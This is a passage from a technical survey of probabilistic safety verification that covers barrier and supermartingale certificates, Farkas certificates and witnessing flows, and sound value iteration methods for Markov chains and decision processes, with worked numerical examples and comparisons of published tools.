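In control theory, the argument goes back to work on stochastic stability in the 1960s. Oumer and colleagues cite Harold Kushner's work of 1967 for the convention of stopping a process when it reaches the boundary of the region under study. The details of the stopping matter. In their version, a process that is about to leave the region stays at its last state inside, where h can be large, while here an exit sets h to 0. If we treated state 4 of the running example their way, the condition at state 2 would be

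0.4·h(2) + 0.1·h(3) + 0.5·h(2) ≤ h(2),

which means h(2) ≥ h(3) ≥ 1, and the bound for A would be 1 instead of 1/6. Their convention is meant for noise that pushes a system outside the modelled region, not for a task that has ended, and it would be a bad choice for the latter.

The name "barrier certificate" dates from 2004. As Oumer and colleagues describe it, Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie first used such functions for systems without randomness. Their function is positive on unsafe states, zero or negative on initial states, and never increases as the system moves, so the system cannot get from an initial state to an unsafe one. Together with George Pappas, they extended the idea to random systems in papers of 2004 and 2007. In the random case, the function may sometimes increase, but not on average, and it is at most p on initial states and at least 1 on unsafe states. Oumer and colleagues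 credit the 2007 paper with the theorem that such a function guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − p. The probability theory behind this was decades old by then, but its use as a safety proof that a computer can search for was new.

The papers on p-safety start from the probability itself. Wisniewski, Bujorianu and Sloth (2020), in *p-Safe Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Processes*, distinguish a strong version from a weak one. The strong version requires the risk from every starting state to be at most p, while the weak version requires this only of the average risk over a random starting state. They compute both for a limited period, using occupation measures (the expected time the process spends in each part of the state space) rather than certificates.

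The supermartingale proof also covers the weak version. If the starting state is random, E[M_0] is the average of h over the possible starting states, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If the running example starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, the certificate (0.12, 0.2, 1) bounds the average risk by (0.12 + 0.2)/2 = 0.16. The true average risk is about 0.131.

Bujorianu and colleagues then extended the certificate to Markov chains, and Wisniewski and Bujorianu extended it to a broad class of continuous-time processes. Both papers also prove more than the supermartingale argument, which shows only that s ≤ h. They use a theorem of Gilbert Hunt from potential theory, the study of superharmonic functions, to show that s is the greatest lower bound of all functions h that satisfy the inequalities.

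## How close to the true probability can the bound come, and what if no certificate exists?

In a finite chain the bound can be exact, because the safety function s is itself a certificate. Since s is a probability, it is never negative, and it equals 1 on U and 0 on E. Outside U and E, the one-step equation gives Ps = s. On U, Ps ≤ s also holds, because s is 1 there and an average of probabilities cannot exceed 1. If p is the largest value of s on A, all four inequalities hold.

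No certificate can prove a smaller p, because every certificate lies on or above s. The minimum of the linear program is therefore the exact risk from the worst state in A. Bujorianu and colleagues state this as Theorem 1 of their paper and write out the linear program in a remark after it. In the running example the minimum is 1/6, so no certificate exists for p = 0.15.

If we minimize a weighted sum of the values of h, with a positive weight on each state, instead of minimizing p, the only solution is s, because any other certificate is at least s at every state and greater than s at some state.

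### Where Hunt's theorem comes in

Bujorianu and colleagues prove Theorem 1 by a longer route, through Hunt's theorem, which gives s(x) as a greatest lower bound at each state x separately. The linear program needs a single h for all of A, but the h that comes close to s might differ from one starting state to another. The rest of their proof resolves this with the known result that, among the superharmonic functions that are at least 1 on U, a single one is smallest at every state.

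For a chain we can do without Hunt's theorem, since we can check directly that s satisfies the inequalities. In continuous time s can fail to be a certificate, and then the theorem does real work. Take the Brownian particle on the disk of radius 10 again, with A the points at distance 5 or more from the center, but shrink U to the center point alone. Brownian motion in the plane hits a given point with probability 0, so the true risk on A is 0. For every small ε > 0, the function

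min(1, ε·ln(10/r))

is a certificate, and it bounds the risk on A by ε·ln 2. We can make this bound as small as we like, but no single certificate gives 0. The function s, which is 1 at the center and 0 elsewhere, doesn't qualify. Wisniewski and Bujorianu require that the expected value of h a short time later tends to h as that time shrinks. From the center, the expected value of s is 0 after any positive time, however short, while s itself is 1 there. Hunt's theorem covers this case because it claims only a greatest lower bound.

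### Building certificates from visit counts

For the running example, the certificates are the points (h(1), h(2), h(3)) that satisfy h(3) ≥ 1, h(2) ≥ h(3)/6 and h(1) ≥ (4/7)·h(2). They form a convex region of three-dimensional space with flat sides and a single corner, s = (2/21, 1/6, 1). The state-by-state minimum of two certificates is at least as close to this corner as either of them.

Bujorianu and colleagues describe all the certificates with the Green matrix G. Its entry G(x, y) is the expected number of times a run that starts in x visits state y before the exit. Here runs continue after they enter U, so they can visit state 3 more than once.

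| Start | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/7 | 20/21 | 4/21 |
| 2 | 0 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each column of this table is a function h of the starting state. Column 3, for example, is h = (4/21, 1/3, 2), the expected number of visits to state 3. If the chain is in another state, one step does not change the expected number of visits still to come. If the chain is in state 3, one step lowers that number by exactly 1, because the present visit is no longer counted. So Ph = h except at state 3, where Ph = h − 1. The same holds for the other columns at their own states, so every column satisfies Ph ≤ h.

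Half of column 3 is (2/21, 1/6, 1), which equals s because a run that reaches state 3 visits it twice on average. The expected number of visits is therefore twice the probability of reaching it.

We can write any certificate for this chain as a sum of columns with non-negative weights. The weight of column j is h(j) − (Ph)(j), the expected drop in h after one step from state j. For h = (0.12, 0.2, 1) the weights are 0.004, 0.02 and 0.5. The column 3 term equals the true risk s, and the other two terms add the excess over it, which is zero when their weights are zero.

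In their Theorem 2, Bujorianu and colleagues try to shorten the list of columns by keeping only those whose largest value on A is no more than their smallest value on U. In the running example only column 3 passes this test, so the theorem would leave the multiples of s as the only certificates. But (0.12, 0.2, 1) is a certificate and not a multiple of s, so the theorem can't be right as stated. The preceding proposition, which keeps all the columns and then imposes h ≥ 1 on U, does not have this problem.

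The table also shows how much a safety margin raises the bound. The function s satisfies Ph ≤ h with equality at every state outside U and E, so even a tiny rounding error can break the inequality. The smallest function that satisfies it at those states with a margin ε is s + ε·t, where t(x) is the expected number of steps before a run from x stops. In the running example, t(2) = 5/3 and t(1) = 10/7 + 20/21, or about 2.4. A margin of 0.001 then raises the bound for A from 0.1667 to 0.1683, which hardly matters. For a task that takes a million steps on average, the same margin would add 1,000 to the bound. Keeping the addition below 0.001 would require a margin of less than a billionth, so long tasks need far more precise arithmetic than short ones.

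In an infinite chain the columns of G may not produce every certificate. An earlier example was the walk that moves right with probability 1/3 and left with probability 2/3, with U = {3} and the certificate h(x) = 2^(x−3). There Ph = h everywhere, so all the weights would be 0. Bujorianu and colleagues deal with this by dividing each column by its value at a fixed reference state, which gives what potential theorists call the Martin kernel. For the walk, with reference state 0, the scaled column for state j is 2^x at every x up to j, provided that j ≥ 0. As j moves off to the right, the scaled columns tend to 2^x, which is the missing certificate up to a constant factor. (The bound itself needs no such limit. One third of column 3 is min(1, 2^(x−3)), which is exactly s.)

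### A flow that refutes a bound

Suppose a solver fails to find a certificate that the set A in the running example is 0.15-safe. A may not be 0.15-safe, or the solver may have a bug. To tell which, we need a proof that no certificate exists, and the visit counts provide one.

Think of probability as a quantity of fluid. We release one unit in A, divided among the starting states in any way we like, and let it move through the chain until it reaches U or E. Write μ(x) for the amount released at x, and y(x) for the expected number of visits to x before the run stops. Each visit to x is either the start of a run or an arrival from some state z, so

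y(x) = μ(x) + Σ_z y(z)·P(z, x) for every x outside U and E.

The sum runs over the states outside U and E. If no unsafe state is in A, the amount that ends up in U is

Σ_z y(z)·P(z, U),

where P(z, U) is the probability of stepping from z into U.

If everything starts in state 2, state 1 receives nothing, so y(1) = 0. The balance at state 2 is y(2) = 1 + 0.4·y(2), which gives y(2) = 5/3. State 3 receives 0.1·(5/3) = 1/6, and the remaining 5/6 leaves through the exit.

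Bujorianu and colleagues write both balances as a single formula, the evolution equation:

λ = μ + y·(P − I).

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is the distribution of the state in which the run stops, and y is the occupation measure. With the four states in order, μ is (0, 1, 0, 0), y is (0, 5/3, 0, 0), and λ is (0, 0, 1/6, 5/6).

If we multiply both sides by a certificate h and add over the states, the equation becomes

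average of h at the stop = average of h at the start − Σ_x y(x)·[h(x) − (Ph)(x)].

Every term in the sum is non-negative, so the average at the stop is no larger than the average at the start, which is at most p. The average at the stop is also at least the amount that reached U, because h ≥ 1 there and h = 0 on E. A certificate for p can therefore exist only if p is at least that amount. Here the amount is 1/6, which is greater than 0.15, so no certificate for 0.15 exists.

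Someone who distrusts the fluid picture can check this with school algebra. Multiply the inequality at state 2 by the visit count 5/3, multiply h(3) ≥ 1 by the delivered amount 1/6, and multiply h(2) ≤ p by the released amount 1. The sum is

(5/3)·[0.6·h(2) − 0.1·h(3)] + (1/6)·[h(3) − 1] + [p − h(2)] = p − 1/6.

For a valid certificate all three brackets are non-negative, so p ≥ 1/6. The unknown values of h have cancelled out.

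Finding the flow that delivers the most to U is another linear program, the dual of the one for p. A flow that starts in state 1 delivers only 2/21, and one split evenly between the two states delivers about 0.131, so neither refutes 0.15. The best flow starts in the worst state of A and delivers exactly the minimum p of the original program. If a modeller fixes the starting distribution in advance, the flow gives the average risk over that distribution, which is the quantity in weak p-safety.

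If we replace the equals sign in the balance by ≤, so that the flow may lose some fluid at each state, the amount delivered to U is still a valid lower bound, although the proof now also needs h ≥ 0. For instance, with y(2) = 1.6, the balance at state 2 is 1.6 ≤ 1 + 0.64, and the flow delivers 0.16. This is still enough to refute a bound of 0.15, so we don't have to compute 5/3 exactly.

Proving a lower bound with a function on the states takes more than reversing the inequalities. The reversed conditions require a function g that is 0 on E, at most 1 on U and satisfies g ≤ Pg elsewhere. If a safe state z leads only to itself, then g(z) = 1 satisfies g ≤ Pg, although the risk from z is 0. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* that, for this reason, the fixed-point certificates of Chatterjee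 and colleagues need a second certificate to show that the true probability is positive wherever the claimed lower bound is. A flow doesn't need a second certificate, because fluid that goes to z never arrives in U.

### Either a certificate or a flow

For a finite chain there is no third case. Either a certificate for p exists, or a flow from A delivers more than p to U. We can see this directly from s. If s ≤ p on A, then s is a certificate. If s(x) > p at some x in A, we start the flow at x and use the expected visit counts. (A trap like z would collect infinitely many visits, but since a flow may lose fluid, we can set the counts to 0 at every state from which the chain cannot reach U.)

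The same conclusion follows from Farkas' lemma, a general fact about linear inequalities that the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas published in 1902. For a matrix M and a vector b, exactly one of two things exists:

- a vector z ≥ 0 with Mz ≤ b;
- a vector y ≥ 0 with yM ≥ 0 and yb < 0.

The two cannot both exist, since they would give 0 ≤ yMz ≤ yb < 0. The main content of the lemma is that one of them always exists. So whenever a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction. For the safety inequalities, these multipliers are the visit counts, the released amounts and the delivered amounts.

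A failed search therefore proves that the bound is false if it covers every function on a finite set of states. The solver can return the multipliers as proof, and anyone can check them with a few sums. If the search covers only functions of a special form, such as polynomials of low degree, its failure does not prove the bound false, because a certificate of another form may exist.

The argument requires a finite chain. For the walk that drifts to the left, with U = {3}, the counts y(x) = 2^(−x) − 1/8 for x ≤ 2 balance at every state even when nothing is released. At x = 2, for example, the count is 1/8, and the inflow from x = 1 is (1/3)·(3/8) = 1/8. Yet the flow delivers 1/24 to state 3. The fluid comes in from infinitely far to the left, where the counts grow without limit. If we added multiples of this flow to a genuine one, we could appear to refute the correct bound of 1/8 for a start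 at 0. This can't happen in a finite chain, because the amounts that reach U and E add up to no more than the amount released.

A certificate bounds the true risk from above, and a flow bounds it from below. Baier and colleagues bound the risk at every state by releasing one unit of flow at each state instead of one unit in total. In the running example, the flow with y(1) = 1.4 and y(2) = 2.6 satisfies the balance with one unit released at each of states 1 and 2, and it delivers 0.26, so s(1) + s(2) is at least 0.26. The certificate (0.096, 0.167, 1) gives h(1) + h(2) = 0.263, so it exceeds the true risks by at most 0.003 in total. The risk is therefore between 0.093 and 0.096 from state 1, and between 0.164 and 0.167 from state 2.

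### Farkas certificates in model checking

Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm are programs that compute probabilities for finite models of protocols, algorithms and other systems. In *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) proposed that such programs return solutions of linear inequalities as proofs of their answers. For decision processes, where a flow has one visit count for each state-action pair, they derive certificates for upper and lower bounds on both the largest and the smallest probability that any policy can produce.

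Their models have two final states, called goal and fail, and the certificates bound the probability of reaching goal. For a safety claim, goal has to be the unsafe state. They assume that every run ends in one of the two states under any policy, and they use a standard preprocessing step to collapse parts of the model where this fails. Under that assumption, h ≥ 0 follows from the other conditions, so their upper-bound certificates don't have to require it.

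A flow that refutes a bound can also show why the bound fails. Funke and colleagues look for a witnessing subsystem, a small part of the model that produces a probability of at least some threshold even if every transition out of it goes to fail. The states with positive visit counts in the flow form a witnessing subsystem, and every witnessing subsystem contains the states of some such flow. In the running example, the flow that refutes 0.15 visits only state 2, so an engineer can ignore state 1 and look at the 0.1 probability that state 2 leads to state 3.

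Finding the smallest witness means finding a flow with as many zeros as possible, which is much harder than finding just any flow. Funke and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for chains without cycles, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in all cases. They do give a fast algorithm for tree-shaped chains.

They also propose a shortcut that first minimizes the sum of the visit counts, then gives each state a weight of 1 divided by its count and solves the program again. States with small counts get large weights, which tends to push their counts to zero. In their tests on a model of an anonymity protocol, the first reweighting made the witnesses smaller, and further rounds changed little.

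Funke and colleagues compared the shortcut with COMICS, an existing tool that builds subsystems for Markov chains by adding one likely path after another. COMICS took longer as the threshold rose, while the shortcut's running time did not depend on the threshold. On a file-transfer protocol with 15,875 states, one mode of COMICS reported errors at high thresholds and the other ran out of memory. The shortcut has two versions, one based on flows and one based on state functions. In each of the two protocols, a different version found smaller witnesses than COMICS, and Funke and colleagues could not yet explain why. For decision processes with up to 36,850 states, the shortcut took less than five minutes. The exact search for a smallest witness hit the 30-minute limit on almost every model.

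Funke and colleagues recomputed the probabilities in their subsystems with PRISM and found deviations from the threshold in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, all smaller than 10⁻⁸. They attribute these to floating-point arithmetic in PRISM and in their own solvers. Even so, a certificate that misses its threshold by any amount does not prove the claim.

### Several requirements at once

A server may have to answer requests with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01. In a Markov chain we can check such requirements one at a time, because each probability is fixed. In a Markov decision process, one policy might meet the first requirement and another the second, so we have to check whether a single policy can meet both. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extended Farkas certificates to this case. A single flow now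 has to send enough to each of several sets. A certificate that no policy meets all the requirements gives each one a weight and bounds the weighted sum of the probabilities under every policy.

Baier and colleagues also handle requirements about infinite runs, such as returning to some state infinitely often. They reduce these to which sets of states a run ends up in. The reduction depends on a list of the largest sets in which a policy can keep the process forever while still moving between any two states in the set. A wrong list would invalidate the result, so they certify the list too. For each set, the certificate labels the states with numbers that decrease along some path to a central state, and with other numbers that show how the central state reaches all the rest. Further numbers prove that no set on the list could be larger.

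Their tool, written in C++, extends Storm. It stores the transition probabilities as fractions and uses exact arithmetic to compute and check the certificates. On 167 models from a standard benchmark collection, certifying the list of sets added less than 25 percent to the running time in about 88 percent of cases. In a few cases it almost doubled the time or exceeded the ten-minute limit, mostly on models with more than 15 million states or very many such sets.

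In tests of full certificates on 165 instances with several requirements, many took at most twice as long as the same computation without a certificate, but a few took far longer. A certificate's size grows in proportion to the model's size but exponentially with the number of requirements, so the method suits a large model with a few requirements better than a small model with many.

Baier and colleagues compared their tool with the one by Chatterjee and colleagues on 72 problems with a single requirement. Both tools always produced valid certificates, but the older one was faster because the Farkas method must also compute the visit counts. Speed is therefore not a reason to use flows for a single probability bound.

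Finding small witnesses was still slow. Baier and colleagues looked for smallest witnesses for 12 properties of a chain with only 128 states, which models a protocol that passes tokens around a ring. The better of their two methods exceeded the ten-minute limit on three of the properties.

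## How do the inequalities follow from dynamic programming?

The faster tool in that comparison, by Chatterjee and colleagues, gets its certificates from dynamic programming. This method expresses the value of each state through the values of the states one step later, and applies this rule repeatedly until the values settle. When the value is the risk, the rule leads directly to the certificate inequalities. It also gives a second proof that the inequalities bound the risk, which does not need supermartingales.

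### One operator for three inequalities

For a function h on the states, let Th be the function with

(Th)(x) = 1 if x is in U

(Th)(x) = 0 if x is in E

(Th)(x) = (Ph)(x) at every other state.

We can call the states outside U and E undecided, since a run there has neither failed nor finished. If h is the true risk one step from now, Th is the true risk now. The safety function therefore satisfies s = Ts, which makes it a fixed point of T, a function that T leaves unchanged. (This is the Bellman equation for the risk. When an agent chooses the actions, it also contains a minimum or maximum over them.)

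Every certificate h satisfies Th ≤ h, because Th = 1 ≤ h on U, Th = h = 0 on E, and Th = Ph ≤ h at the undecided states. As we saw earlier, min(h, 1) is also a certificate, so it satisfies the same condition, and its values lie between 0 and 1 like probabilities.

Conversely, suppose that h has values between 0 and 1 and Th ≤ h. Then h = 1 on U, and Ph ≤ h at the undecided states. This inequality also holds on U, because h = 1 there and an average of numbers up to 1 can't exceed 1. Setting h to 0 on E can only lower the averages elsewhere, so the inequalities still hold, and the new h is a certificate for p equal to its largest value on A.

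Wisniewski and Bujorianu write the equation for the undecided states as S = QS + K, where Q holds the transition probabilities among those states and K(x) is the probability of stepping from x into U. The expected total cost of a task satisfies the same kind of equation, V = QV + R, where R(x) is the cost of one visit to x. The risk is thus an expected total cost in which each visit to an undecided state x has cost K(x). In the running example, a process that starts in state 2 visits that state 5/3 times on average, with a cost of 0.1 per visit, which again gives 1/6.

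### The proof by monotonicity

The proof uses only the monotonicity of T, which means that if f ≤ g at every state, then Tf ≤ Tg at every state. This holds because an average cannot fall when the numbers in it rise.

Let v_0 be the function that is 1 on U and 0 elsewhere, and let v_n be the result of applying T to v_0 n times. Then v_n(x) is the probability that a run from x enters U before E within n steps. This holds for n = 0, and each application of T adds one step. As n grows, v_n(x) increases to s(x).

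Take any h ≥ 0 with Th ≤ h. Since h ≥ 1 on U, we have v_0 ≤ h. Applying T to both sides gives v_1 ≤ Th ≤ h, and repeating this step gives v_n ≤ h for every n. In the limit, s ≤ h.

Every non-negative fixed point of T also satisfies Th ≤ h, so it is at least s in every state. This proves the result cited earlier from Cameron, that s is the least non-negative solution of its equations.

Chatterjee and colleagues derive the rule "Th ≤ h implies s ≤ h" from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which covers any monotone operator, linear or not, on functions with values between 0 and 1. By this theorem, the least fixed point s of T is the greatest lower bound of all h with Th ≤ h. For a chain, Bujorianu and colleagues obtain the same description of s from Hunt's theorem.

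The supermartingale proof works forwards from one starting state, whereas T works backwards from U and covers all starting states at once, but both give the same numbers. For the certificate h = (0.12, 0.2, 1) and a start in state 1, the supermartingale proof gave averages of h of 0.12, 0.116, 0.1068 and so on. These are also the values at state 1 when we apply T to h repeatedly. The probabilities of having failed by step n, which were 0, 0, 0.04 and 0.068, are v_n(1).

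The supermartingale proof gives more information about individual runs, such as Ville's bound on the chance that h ever reaches a given level. The monotonicity proof gives us an algorithm. It is also easier to extend, because it works for any monotone T whose least fixed point is the probability we want.

### Value iteration from below and from above

Applying T repeatedly is called value iteration. At state 2 of the running example, each step replaces the value v with 0.4·v + 0.1. The table shows the result for three starting values.

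| Steps | Starting from 0 | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.172 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.1688 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.1624 | 0.1675 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.1650 | 0.1670 | 0.1752 |

All three columns approach 1/6, and each step multiplies the distance to it by 0.4, the probability of staying in state 2. After three steps, the answer lies between 0.156 and 0.1688.

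The middle column starts from the certificate (0.12, 0.2, 1), and every later value in it also comes from a certificate. If Th ≤ h, then applying T to both sides gives T(Th) ≤ Th, so Th is also a certificate. One step turns (0.12, 0.2, 1) into (0.116, 0.18, 1), which lowers the proven bound for A from 0.2 to 0.18. Repeating this step can tighten a loose certificate, and the proof is valid whenever you stop.

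The right column starts from the trivial certificate, which is 1 at every state outside E. After n steps it exceeds the left column by the probability that a run is still undecided. For state 2 this probability is 0.4ⁿ, so the gap after three steps is 0.064.

### Solutions that are not the risk

The column that starts from 1 approaches 1/6 only because the chain is certain to leave state 2 eventually. In an earlier example, state a led to an unsafe state with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a harmless state z that leads only to itself. The equation s = Ts for these states is

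s(a) = 1/2 + s(z)/2

s(z) = s(z)

The equations have a solution for every number c, with s(z) = c and s(a) = (1 + c)/2. The true risk from z is 0, so c = 0 is correct and gives s(a) = 1/2. Setting c = 1 wrongly makes failure certain from both states. Setting c = −1 gives s(a) = 0, which is the false bound that the condition h ≥ 0 ruled out. Value iteration from below reaches the correct values in one step, but if it starts from 1, it stays at 1 in both states.

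These false solutions don't invalidate an upper bound, since every non-negative solution lies on or above s, but they can make the bound useless. They are a problem when we want a lower bound, or want the iterations from above and below to meet.

In a finite chain, we can remove them by searching for all states from which the chain cannot reach U and fixing their values at 0. The search only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Afterwards s = Ts has exactly one solution. (When an agent chooses the actions, it may also be able to circle forever among states from which it could reach U, and these loops need a further repair.)

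Wisniewski and Bujorianu instead assume that the process leaves the undecided states with probability 1. They conclude that S = QS + K has only one solution and that value iteration converges to it from any starting function. This is right for a finite chain, because the iterate's distance from s after n steps is at most the largest starting distance times the probability that the process is still in an undecided state, and that probability tends to 0.

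But they also allow infinitely many states, and then the starting function has to be bounded. The symmetric random walk with U = {1} is a counterexample. From any state to the left of 1, the walk reaches 1 with certainty, so it satisfies the assumption and s = 1. Yet the function

h(x) = 1 + c·(1 − x)

solves the equation for every c, because its value at x is the average of its values at x − 1 and x + 1. Value iteration that starts from this function never moves. For c = −1 it is h(x) = x, the function that seemed to prove zero risk for this walk.

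The assumption also excludes the robot that wanders a corridor forever.

### When can value iteration stop?

Value iteration from below is the standard method in probabilistic model checkers. They usually stop iterating when no value changes by more than a threshold in one step, and a common default is 10⁻⁶. But the change at step n is the probability of failing at exactly step n, and a small probability at that step doesn't bound the total probability of failing at later steps.

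Suppose that, at each step from some state, a run fails with probability 10⁻⁷, exits with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays. Failure and exit are equally likely, so the true risk is 1/2. The first iteration raises the value from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports a risk of one in ten million. Many tools instead use the relative change, which is the change divided by the new value. The iteration then stops after about 900,000 steps with a value of about 0.083, which is closer to the true risk but still far too low.

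Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the error can be arbitrarily large for any threshold. Value iteration from below also always understates the risk, so the error can make an unsafe process look safe.

This rule stayed in use for a long time because it usually works. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) reports that the result is within the requested accuracy on most of the case studies tried. The first counterexamples were artificial, but researchers later found others in benchmarks and real case studies.

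Haddad and Monmege (2014), in *Reachability in MDPs*, solved the problem with interval iteration, which runs value iteration from 0 and from 1 at the same time and stops when the two are close enough. They first have to analyze and transform the model so that the two sequences have the same limit, because of the false solutions. For the slow state above, the gap after n steps is (1 − 2·10⁻⁷)ⁿ, so the program needs about 69 million steps to bring the gap down to 10⁻⁶, but it does not stop at the wrong answer.

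They also improved the bound on how many iterations are enough to recover the exact values. If the transition probabilities are fractions, the values of s are fractions with bounded denominators, so a narrow enough interval contains only one possible value. The equation for state 2, written in whole numbers, is 6·s(2) = 1, so s(2) must be a multiple of 1/6. The interval from 0.156 to 0.1688 contains only one such multiple, so three steps from each side would identify the exact value.

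### Guess an upper bound, then prove it

Starting from 1 can waste a lot of work when the risk is small. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) presents an alternative that derives upper bounds during the iteration and makes more progress per step, according to Hartmanns and Kaminski. The method still needs the transformation that makes the solution unique.

Hartmanns and Kaminski keep the ordinary iteration from below and look for a certificate afterwards. Their method, optimistic value iteration, works as follows:

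1. Iterate from below until the usual stopping rule applies.
2. Raise every value slightly to get a guess u for an upper bound.
3. Apply T to u. If no value rises, u is a certificate, and the method stops once u is close enough to the lower values.
4. If every value rises, or if some value falls below the lower one, drop the guess and return to the first step with a stricter threshold.
5. If some values rise and others fall, apply T again.

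Suppose we want the values in the running example to within 0.01 and also use 0.01 as the threshold. The iteration from below stops after five steps at 0.0898 for state 1 and 0.1650 for state 2. Adding 0.01 gives the guess (0.0998, 0.1750, 1). Applying T once gives (0.0999, 0.1700, 1), which is slightly higher at state 1. Applying T again gives (0.0980, 0.1680, 1). This lowers the values at states 1 and 2, which proves that (0.0999, 0.1700, 1) is a certificate.

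Applying T once also turns the invalid certificate (0.1, 0.2, 1) that Bujorianu and colleagues print into a valid one, (0.11, 0.18, 1).

The first guess failed because it raised the values of both states by the same amount, while state 1 needs a larger increase than state 2. Winkler and Katoen (2023), in *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration*, apply the method to models of recursive programs and choose the increases as a multiple of an approximate eigenvector. In the running example, the vector (4, 1) is an eigenvector, because averaging it over the next undecided states multiplies it by 0.4. Adding 0.01 at state 1 and 0.0025 at state 2 gives the guess (0.0998, 0.1675, 1), which passes the test immediately.

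Optimistic value iteration comes with no guarantee that it will ever stop. An upper bound can be correct without satisfying Tu ≤ u, and repeated applications of T may not fix this. Consider two undecided states a and b, each of which leads to the other with probability 0.9, to an unsafe state with probability 0.05 and to the exit with probability 0.05. The risk from both is 1/2. If we start from 0.7 at a and 0.6 at b and update both at the same time, the values develop as follows:

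| Steps | Value at a | Value at b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.662 | 0.581 |

All these values are true upper bounds, and they converge to 1/2. But at every step one of them rises, so the test never succeeds. Hartmanns and Kaminski report that they never saw this happen with the guesses their program makes. As a precaution, the program drops a guess when checking it takes more than ten times as many iterations as the previous run from below.

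They tested the method on 47 problems about probabilities and 47 about expected costs or rewards, from a standard benchmark collection, with a requested relative accuracy of 10⁻⁶. The method stopped on all of them, and its results were correct wherever a reference answer was available. So were those of interval iteration and sound value iteration, but plain value iteration was sometimes wrong. In most cases the proof added less than 50 percent to the running time of plain value iteration. In many of the cases where it added much more, plain value iteration gave a wrong answer.

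How optimistic value iteration compared with the other two sound methods depended on how the models were prepared. When each method did only the preparation it needs, none was clearly the fastest for probabilities. When all three started from the same fully prepared models, optimistic value iteration was faster on all but six of the probability problems. Its advantage was larger for expected rewards, where interval iteration has no natural upper bound like 1 to start from and must use a very conservative one.

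### Certificates for both sides

Chatterjee and colleagues certify an upper bound with a function h that has values between 0 and 1 and satisfies Th ≤ h.

For a lower bound, a function g with g ≤ Tg is not enough, since g(z) = 1 passes at the harmless state z. The second certificate that they add is a ranking function r, which gives each state a whole number or infinity and satisfies two further conditions:

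- r is 0 on U, and at every undecided state x, r(x) is at least 1 more than the smallest r among the possible next states;
- r(x) is finite at every undecided x where g(x) > 0.

If r(x) is finite, the chain can reach U from x in at most r(x) steps. At z, the condition is r(z) ≥ 1 + r(z), which holds only if r(z) is infinite, so g(z) must be 0.

This is enough in a finite chain. Suppose g exceeded s somewhere, and take a state where the excess is largest. The excess there is at most its average over the next states, so every next state must have the same excess. One of them has a smaller r. If we keep moving to such a state, we eventually reach U, where g is at most 1 and s is 1, which contradicts the positive excess.

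In the running example, g = (0.094, 0.166, 1) and r = (2, 1, 0) form a valid lower certificate, with entries for states 1, 2 and 3 in order. Together with the upper certificate (0.096, 0.167, 1), it places the risk from state 1 between 0.094 and 0.096.

Baier and colleagues distinguish these fixed-point certificates from Farkas certificates and from martingale certificates, which are important for infinite state spaces. For an upper bound on the risk in a chain, all three certificates are the same function h, but the proofs and the methods of finding h differ. For lower bounds, the certificates themselves differ, because g and its ranking function replace the flow.

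### Rounding and running times

In exact arithmetic, interval iteration produces valid certificates at every step. In practice, floating-point errors often make them invalid. Chatterjee and colleagues tested two remedies for this. One is to round every result up in the upper sequence and down in the lower one, which keeps the bounds correct but can slow or even prevent convergence.

The other remedy is smoothing, which moves only part of the way from h to Th:

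γ·h + (1 − γ)·Th, with γ between 0 and 1.

Smoothing does not change which functions pass the test, since this mixture is at most h exactly when Th ≤ h. It slows the iteration, but it makes the values eventually rise or fall steadily, which leaves room for small rounding errors. It also stops the alternation in the example with states a and b. With γ = 1/2, one smoothed step from (0.7, 0.6) gives (0.645, 0.64), and T lowers these values to 0.626 and 0.6305.

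They compared these versions of interval iteration with policy iteration in exact fractions, which for a plain chain means solving the equations exactly. All certificates from the exact method were valid. The best version of interval iteration combined directed rounding with a little smoothing (γ = 0.05). This version and the exact method each solved many problems that the other could not, and together they produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 problems within 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory each.

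Producing a certificate typically made the exact method take up to twice as long, and interval iteration about 1.5 to 4 times as long. The computation usually finished within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time for those with more than ten million. The verified checker needed a few seconds for 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, with much of that time spent reading the files. The correctness proof does not cover the translation of a model description into states and transition probabilities, so a mistake in that step would give a valid certificate for the wrong chain.

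One can prove the solver itself correct instead of checking each answer. Kohlen and colleagues did this for interval iteration in Isabelle/HOL, from the mathematics to low-level code with directed rounding, and in their tests the resulting program was competitive with existing tools. They justify the effort by noting that the published pseudocode of sound value iteration contains a subtle omission that shows up on only one of the 78 models in the benchmark collection, and that an existing implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs. A verified solver needs no certificate for each answer, but any change to the algorithm requires a new proof.

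## What changes when an agent chooses the actions?

We now give state 2 of the running example a second action. The original action, which we call careful, stays in state 2 with probability 0.4, moves to the unsafe state 3 with probability 0.1 and exits with probability 0.5. The new action, which we call quick, moves to state 3 with probability 0.3 and exits with probability 0.7. State 1 still has only one action.

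From state 2, an agent that is always careful has a risk of 1/6, and one that is always quick has a risk of 0.3. The claim that state 2 is 0.2-safe is now ambiguous. It is false if it means the risk is at most 0.2 whatever the agent does, but true if it means the agent can keep the risk to at most 0.2.

### Every policy is safe

Write (P_u h)(x) for the expected value of h one step after the agent takes action u in state x. A certificate for every policy has to satisfy

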